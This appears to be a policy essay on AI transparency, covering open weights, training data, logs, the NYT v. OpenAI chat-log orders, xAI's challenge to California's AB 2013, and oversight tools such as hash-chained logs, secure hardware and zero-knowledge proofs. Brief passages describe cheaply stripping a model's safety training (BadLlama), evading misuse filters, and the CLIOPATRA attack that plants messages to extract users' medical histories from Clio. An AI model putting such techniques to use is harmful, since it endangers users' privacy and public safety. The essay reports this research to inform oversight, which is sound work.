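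The difficulty of explaining a model is also a poor excuse for withholding documents about it. The software company may not be able to trace one ranking through a trillion weights, but it knows which version of the model it used, what instructions it gave and how often the tool agreed with expert graders. The laboratory knows how it tested the model and what went wrong. Both may have commercial or legal reasons to keep some of this secret, but they don't need advances in interpretability to disclose it.

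## What would full disclosure expose?

Publishing a list of the websites in a training dataset is unlikely to hurt anyone. Making a user's conversation about an illness public could hurt that user badly, and making a dangerous model public could hurt people who have never used AI. A single disclosure rule for all of these would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

### Weights

A company can't take back weights it has published, and people can cheaply undo its safeguards by training their copies further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Meta model with 13 billion weights for less than $200, and the model largely kept its general abilities.

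Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

The added risk also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring them. Models have become much more capable since, so that finding is a poor guide to the best ones today. Before releasing a model, a company could remove the safeguards from a copy and measure how much more it would help a malicious person than the models already available.

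Publishing a model's weights also has large benefits. Researchers can study the model without asking permission, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma, and a bank can run its own copy, which no laboratory can replace without warning. For most models, which can't do anything very dangerous, these benefits probably outweigh the risk.

Publishing the hiring tool's weights would let an applicant score 10,000 versions of her CV at home and send in the best one. This would be unfair to honest applicants, but the software company could avoid it by giving the weights only to an auditor.

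### Training data

Training data often contains personal details and copyrighted text, so publishing the data in full would spread both further. But keeping it secret doesn't fully protect anyone, because models can reproduce some of what they were trained on. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Some contained people's contact details.

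Publishing a dataset can also help people find material that shouldn't be in it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material through LAION-5B, a public list of links to nearly six billion images. He could check the list because it was public, but anyone looking for such images could use it too. Its publisher took it offline and released a cleaned version the next year. If a company's private dataset had the same problem, outsiders might never find out.

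Describing the training data carries far less risk than releasing it. A description also has uses beyond copyright. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief in which a group of AI researchers warned an American court that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", meaning that a model has already seen the test questions. If the 300 expert-graded CVs were in the hiring tool's training data, for example, its 90% agreement with the experts would mean very little.

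Companies object that some descriptions are impossible to produce. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this argument about a California bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. It argues that the necessary information often doesn't exist. This is a strong objection to a complete list of works and owners, like the one the European Parliament wants, because copyright is automatic and nobody keeps a register of who wrote each post on a web forum.

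The objection is much weaker against a list of sources. A company that downloaded a forum knows the forum's address and when it downloaded the material. The EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template for that summary includes a list of the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of material taken.

### Misuse filters

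Filters are the clearest case for keeping some details secret. Someone who knew exactly what a filter detects could evade it more easily, so publishing its rules, thresholds and test examples would weaken it. But an attacker would gain little from learning which dangers the filters cover, how often they block harmless requests, or whether an outsider has tested them.

If a company monitors very little of its traffic, publishing the share could show attackers which company to target, but the public has a good reason to want the figure. The company could tell a regulator immediately and publish the figure after raising it. Companies could disclose faults in the same order. Announcing that the biological weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off would have been reckless before the company switched them on, but was useful afterwards.

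### Logs and the right to deletion

The bank's logs contain whole CVs, and a chatbot's logs contain whatever people tell it about their health, marriages and debts. Monitoring can expose these records even if nobody publishes them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

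Logging rules are also in tension with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, and it often lets people demand deletion. Once the AI Act's retention rule applies, however, the bank's logs will have to be kept for at least six months.

The GDPR resolves much of this conflict itself. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the bank to delete her record after two months. The bank can refuse, because the right to deletion doesn't apply where EU law requires an organisation to keep the data. After six months it needs another legal ground, and it could reasonably reduce what it keeps in stages:

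| Record | How long the bank keeps it | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| The full log: CV, score, model version and recruiter's decision | Six months | The AI Act's logging duty |
| Logs that a discrimination claim might need | Until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed | Legal claims |
| A random sample without names, to check the tool against later job performance | About two years | A legitimate interest, if the bank can show that it needs the sample |
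| Monthly totals for large groups of applicants | Indefinitely | None needed, because the totals no longer identify anyone |

All of these periods except the first are illustrative, and the third row is the most open to dispute. A CV without a name may still identify its owner if it lists three employers and an unusual degree. The bank can limit this risk by keeping only a few thousand of the 200,000 CVs and letting only a small team open them.

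### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a court wanted logs that users expected to be deleted. The Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers have joined the litigation. They want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, a defence in American law that allows some copying without permission. The logs are the best evidence of how often users receive copied text.

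| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to preserve output logs, including deleted chats |
| May 2025 | The Times demands 1.4 billion conversations, by OpenAI's account |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to keep newly deleted chats ends |
| 7 November 2025 | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds that order |
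| 9 March 2026 | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs |
| July 2026 | The publishers ask the court to sanction OpenAI |

The preservation order covered temporary chats and output that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days, Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The publishers suspected people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their history afterwards, Futurism reports. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and suggested that its user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

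For about four and a half months, deleting a chat didn't erase it. That was a large loss of privacy to impose on millions of people who had no part in the case, given that the publishers were guessing about why some users deleted chats. Preserving a random sample of deleted chats would have tested the guess with much less harm to privacy.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers. OpenAI proposed searching them and handing over only those that involved the publishers' work. Both judges rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers had a legitimate use for the other conversations, which bear on fair use because they show what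 people mostly do with ChatGPT.

Judge Wang relied on two protections for users' privacy. OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order would restrict who could see the logs and how they could use them. OpenAI had failed to show that users were still at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The court order matters a lot because the removal of identifying details is bound to be imperfect. If OpenAI missed an identifying detail in one of every 1,000 conversations, the sample of 20 million would contain 20,000 that somebody could trace to a person.

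A smaller sample might have been enough to measure copying. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced an article, a random sample of one million would contain about 100 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A sample of 20 million would narrow the margin to about 4%. The larger sample is more useful to a small publisher looking for its own articles, which may turn up very rarely.

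OpenAI complied with the order, which it calls an invasion of users' privacy in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It adds that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in a different case. Judge Wang's March order for another 88 million conversations covers output from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

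The publishers now allege that OpenAI misled the court. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports their claim that the company had held anonymised samples of about 10 million and 78 million conversations since before the lawsuit and had already searched them for copied text, while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult and risky for privacy. The samples total 88 million, so they are probably the logs that Judge Wang ordered in March. The publishers also say that OpenAI made the 20 million conversations almost useless with about 19 billion automatic redactions, or about 950 per conversation. OpenAI calls the allegations of concealment false.

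Even if the publishers are right and OpenAI used its customers' privacy partly as an excuse, that privacy would still deserve protection. The larger copyright question was still open on 2 November, when the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Trade secrets and free speech

American companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the Constitution. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a brief summary that it said revealed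 no trade secrets.

xAI argued that the law would take its property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't claimed that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. He complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals", in words quoted by Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also thought it too early to call the law unconstitutionally vague, and noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

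The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and the outcome depends largely on how strict a test the court applies:

| Test | What California has to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A law that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
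| The *Zauderer* test, for factual and uncontroversial product information | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | California and its supporters |

Judge Bernal saw the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since the evidence didn't yet show whether the law went further than necessary. But xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

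xAI relies heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case brought by Musk's social media company. That case concerned a California law that required platforms to report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. In December 2023 Judge William Shubb refused to block it, reasoning that the required statistics were "purely factual", according to JURIST's *X loses preliminary injunction request against California content moderation law* (2023). In September 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that the reports would make a company reveal its opinions on politically charged questions, such as what counts as hate speech. California later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

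Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, stresses that the Ninth Circuit distinguished between a company's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, and its reasons for them. The number of images in a dataset is much more like an ingredient on a food label than an opinion about hate speech. xAI has a better argument against the parts of AB 2013 that require a developer to explain why it cleaned its data, though those reasons are probably routine in most cases.

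The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. While the appeal is pending, the law remains in force and Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court.

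Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In one respect, these laws may be more vulnerable to challenge than AB 2013, because a safety framework sets out how a company judges catastrophic risk, which is closer to an opinion than a list of datasets is. But a framework mostly describes procedures the company says it follows, and a court could well treat those as facts about a product.

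On 9 November, the same court ruled on another California disclosure law. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Lawmakers who want AI rules to survive legal challenges would be wise to ask mainly for things a company can count.

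### How open are companies now?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. For the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

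| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators with more demanding ones and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies also became less open.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Without the top three companies, the average would have been about 30. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Meta scored only 31 and Mistral 18, although both have released the weights of many models. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens after release. The last category includes much of what monitoring is meant to track.

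The index counts disclosures without verifying them or weighting them by importance. A company could raise its score by publishing harmless details while hiding a serious fault. Still, IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure than the leading laboratories, because its models aren't the ones competitors most want to copy.

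### Dangerous, costly or embarrassing

Companies often have good reasons for secrecy, but the reasons differ a lot in how much weight they deserve. These are examples of what a laboratory or the software company might want to withhold:

| Information | Main harm if the public sees it | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that could help people build weapons | Danger to the public, with no way to undo it | Let evaluators inspect it securely |
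| The exact rules of a misuse filter | Danger to the public until the company changes the filter | Tell the regulator |
| Users' conversations | Harm to users | Show auditors a small sample without names |
| The proportions in which a company mixed its training data | Competitors can copy the work | Tell the regulator, and publish a rough description |
| The broad sources of the data | Lawsuits, and some help to competitors | Publish |
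| Poor results in a fairness test | Lost sales | Publish |

xAI argues in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. That is a real cost to xAI if it found a valuable archive that nobody else had thought of. It would be a good reason to let a company describe one source vaguely, but a poor reason to withhold the whole summary. In any case, AI companies already publish similar facts in the documents they release with their models, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships and users, which would tell a competitor almost nothing.

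There is fairly good evidence that companies overuse secrecy claims. xAI couldn't persuade a judge that it had a specific secret at stake, and the publishers' allegations against OpenAI, if true, are a more serious example. CAIDP supports the law, and its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also objects that xAI is claiming information it took from other people as its own secret. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company's selection of public sources can be valuable even if each source is free. These examples don't show how often companies' claims are unjustified, since outsiders rarely see what a company withheld.

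Most of the harms in the table come from making the information public, and they are much smaller if only a regulator sees it. Confidential reports may also face less strict legal review. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a requirement to speak directly to the public. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, courts review that kind of requirement more strictly than a requirement to report to the government, unless the speech is commercial.

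Information held by a regulator can still be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A regulator should therefore avoid keeping its own copies of weights or conversations if its staff can examine them at the company. Training data summaries and test results are less dangerous to store, and a regulator needs them to judge whether a company's claims of secrecy are justified. If xAI believes one of its datasets is a trade secret, it could show the dataset to a regulator in confidence and explain what is unusual about it.

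## How could outsiders check a model without seeing everything?

An outsider can check many claims about a model without seeing its weights or reading all its users' conversations. For example, a company might prove that it used the same version of a model to rank every applicant, or let an inspector read a few hundred records on its premises. Outsiders won't learn from such checks why the model gave someone a particular rank, but they can answer narrower questions, such as whether the model has become less accurate.

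### Proving that a company followed its rules

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that automated decisions are fair. With machine learning, the code shows how a system learned but not what rule it learned. Even if everyone could read the rule, a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the company had applied it to her.

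"Accountable Algorithms" proposed that organisations prove "procedural regularity" instead of disclosing everything. An organisation would show that it fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, applied it to everyone, can reproduce each decision, and had no control over any random choices. A software company could start by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its hiring tool before applications open. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the tool's version and instructions, but the company can't swap them later without an auditor noticing.

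This would expose a company that used a different version for one applicant, but, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, it wouldn't show that the version was any good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from society rather than the code. A tool trained on 20 years of a bank's hiring decisions could apply the same rule to everyone and still repeat the bank's old preference for men.

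*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions the idea that people who can see inside a system can therefore control it. Disclosure may achieve little if nobody has the power to act on it, and a company can bury an important fact by releasing more material than anyone can read. Disclosure also leaves individuals to interpret the material themselves. A rejected applicant given 4,000 pages about the hiring tool would probably learn less from them than from a short letter by an inspector who had read them. It therefore makes sense to direct most disclosure to people with the time to study it and the legal power to order a correction.

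### More detail for fewer people

The simplest way is to disclose information at three levels. The software company could publish a summary stating that its tool agrees with experts on 90% of CVs. It would also give the regulator a fuller report, which might show that agreement is only 78% for translated CVs. Inspectors could then visit the company and compare the reported grades for 100 CVs with the experts' original notes.

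On a visit, inspectors can confirm that the report matches the records they read. The public still has to trust the inspectors, who may miss records that nobody shows them. But regulators have inspected banks and drug factories this way for decades.

Outside checks are relatively new for AI. In May 2026, NIST described agreements that let CAISI evaluate frontier developers' models before and after release. The SAFE draft would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies. Fuller access matters, since METR judged Anthropic's monitoring less favorably after reading examples that the public version left out.

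### Patterns from millions of conversations

A company can also have AI read its users' conversations and show outsiders only the patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It has four main steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or users.
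3. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate. Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines.

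The privacy protections also remove detail. Suppose the minimum group size is 50 and a fault affects one conversation in 10,000. A study of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 examples, and Clio would drop them because they fall below the minimum. A higher minimum protects users better but hides more faults.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers chose the questions but saw only the grouped results. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and had trouble catching errors because nobody could read the conversations behind a group. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one even if nothing went wrong.

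Anthropic removed or edited about 2% to 3% of the groups, mainly to avoid showing people how to get around its safeguards. It also left out business customers and those who build products on its models, so a hospital's chatbot running on Claude would not have appeared in the data.

A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) don't think this failure proves that users can't be identified. They planted messages among invented medical conversations in a local copy of Clio and extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

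Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice, partly because an attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance. That protects an occasional study well, but it offers less protection when a regulator asks the same question every three months.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Summaries are only as reliable as the records behind them, and a company could edit its records before an inspection. The company can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new record and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old record also changes the later fingerprints.

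Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Start from 500. For each new score, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the score and keep the last three digits:

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the second score to 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 500 × 31 + 72 = 15,572, so 572 | 572 |
| 2 | 41 | 572 × 31 + 41 = 17,773, so 773 | 572 × 31 + 61 = 17,793, so 793 |
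| 3 | 88 | 773 × 31 + 88 = 24,051, so 051 | 793 × 31 + 88 = 24,671, so 671 |

Suppose the company sends the last fingerprint, 051, to the regulator that evening. If the company later raises the second applicant's score to 61, the chain will end in 671 instead, and the regulator will know that somebody changed the log. Without the evening message, the company could recalculate the whole chain and nobody would notice.

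The toy version has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could quickly find a change that left the last fingerprint the same. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint. Companies can also arrange the fingerprints in a tree, which lets an auditor check one record among a million using about 20 fingerprints. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. The technique is inexpensive and mature, and AI companies could adopt it now.

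### Tests inside secure hardware

An auditor may want to test a model that the company won't share, using questions that the auditor won't share either. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes doing this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and the computer runs it. The hardware then signs a statement of which programs ran and what the result was, and the result goes into a public registry.

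The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. It doesn't prove that the test was good. Nor does it prove that customers use the same model, unless the company also serves them from hardware that can confirm this.

Secure hardware slows a model down only a little. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites losses of 2.9% to 15.4% on one type of Nvidia chip, depending on how busy the chip is. But everyone has to trust the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says such hardware also offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically isn't practical yet for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

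Some organisations are trying to develop the technique further. Anthropic has worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on secure servers that would protect its model weights and its customers' data. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data across organisations. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or receiving a copy (Executive Gov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). The work should inform voluntary standards, but it doesn't give CAISI a right to inspect anyone.

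### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. An AI company would first publish a commitment to its weights. After the model answered a prompt, the company would produce a proof that those weights gave that answer, which anyone could check without seeing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) extended this to whole tests, so a company could prove that a private model had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness.

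Such proofs take far more computing than producing the answers does, but the amount needed is falling. The figures below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Solberg's *Sable* (2026), and Song. Sable proves which model gave an answer but doesn't fully hide the weights, so it isn't a zero-knowledge system.

| System | Model | Cost of a proof | Hides the weights? |
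|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 72 times as long as the model normally takes to read the text | Yes |

These systems' proofs are about a slightly modified version of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up. Sable therefore runs a version that uses only whole numbers. This version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Unless the company serves it to customers, the proof doesn't apply to the model they use.

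Song's design works with the original model. To save money, the company records commitments for all its answers and then proves only a random 1% of them. If a proof takes 72 times as much computing as an answer, this would still add about 72% to the company's computing bill. The default settings also allow a company to skip just under half of the computation without failing the check. For now, such proofs are practical only for spot checks.

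### An intact log can still be incomplete

Cryptography can show that nobody changed a record, but not that the record was complete or that the company measured the right thing. Suppose a medical chatbot makes 400 errors in 10,000 conversations, a rate of 4%. A fault in the phone app keeps 400 of the conversations, containing 80 of the errors, out of the log. The log then shows 320 errors in 9,600 conversations, or 3.3%. Every fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof of the 3.3% figure would still be valid.

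This can happen without any dishonesty. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the current challenges in monitoring. A company could also log everything but count an error only when a user complains, and so miss a patient who took the wrong dose because the answer sounded right.

### Did the medical chatbot get worse?

Suppose the chatbot's maker updates it on 1 June, and a regulator wants to know whether the error rate rose. The regulator doesn't need the weights, the training data or any patient's name. It needs roughly this:

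| Data | Who sees it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of all changes to the model, its instructions and its filters | The regulator; the public sees the date of the update | Changes that nobody recorded |
| The number of conversations each day, and that evening's log fingerprint | The regulator | Conversations that never reached the log |
| 2,000 random question-and-answer pairs from May and 2,000 from June, without names | Clinicians who work for the regulator, on the company's premises | What happened to the patients |
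| The clinicians' verdicts, by criteria they fixed in advance | The regulator; the public sees the totals | Answers on which clinicians disagree |
| Answers from both versions to the same 2,000 questions | The clinicians | How longer conversations would have gone |

The clinicians grade the answers without knowing which month they come from. Say they find 80 errors from May and 120 from June, so the error rate rose from 4% to 6%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

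But the mix of questions may have changed, as the mix of applicants did for the hiring tool, so the update may not be the cause. If both versions get 2% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones wrong, a rise in the share of hard questions from 25% to 50% would account for the whole increase. A tool like Clio could show whether the topics had changed. In its part of the Anthropic pilot, METR made a similar comparison using a sample from before and after a model release.

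A better check is to put the same 2,000 May questions to both versions of the model. The models can run in secure hardware if the company won't hand them over. If the old version gets 4% wrong and the new one 6%, the update probably caused the rise. The check requires the company to keep the old version. It also works poorly for long conversations, because what a patient asks next depends on the last answer.

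The regulator would still know little about rare disasters. Even if none of the 2,000 June answers was life-threatening, the true rate could be as high as about one in 670. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a month, that rate would mean about 1,500 life-threatening ones.

For an investigation of this size, clinicians would cost far more than cryptography. Grading the first 4,000 answers at five minutes each would take clinicians about 330 hours and cost about $50,000 at $150 an hour. Proofs for 4,000 answers would cost about $260 at Sable's price. A proof could confirm which version of the model gave an answer, but a clinician would still have to decide whether the answer was wrong.

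### Who chooses the sample?

If outsiders see only part of the evidence, the company may get to choose which part. A chatbot's maker could offer inspectors 2,000 conversations about colds and leave out the ones about drug doses. An honest company might leave out relevant records by accident if it offers the ones that are easiest to retrieve.

A regulator can check a company's log without reading all of it if the regulator, not the company, chooses which records to inspect. The company first sends the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so that later changes can be detected. The regulator then draws random entry numbers, and the company has to produce the original records for those entries. If the company has changed 1% of the records since it made the fingerprint, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed record. The entry numbers could come from a public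 lottery so that neither side can influence them.

Inspectors can't find conversations that the company left out of the log by sampling the log. They could instead pose as patients, have 100 conversations with the chatbot and later check that all 100 are in the log. If the company had dropped 5% of conversations at random, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly be missing. If it had dropped only those that ended in a complaint, the inspectors would find the gap only if they had ended some of their own conversations with a complaint. Hospitals that use the chatbot may also have their own copies of conversations to compare with the log.

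These checks require a legal right to choose the sample and see the originals, which voluntary agreements may not provide. If the company can't produce an original, the regulator should count it as an error, because otherwise the company could lower its error rate by losing its worst records.
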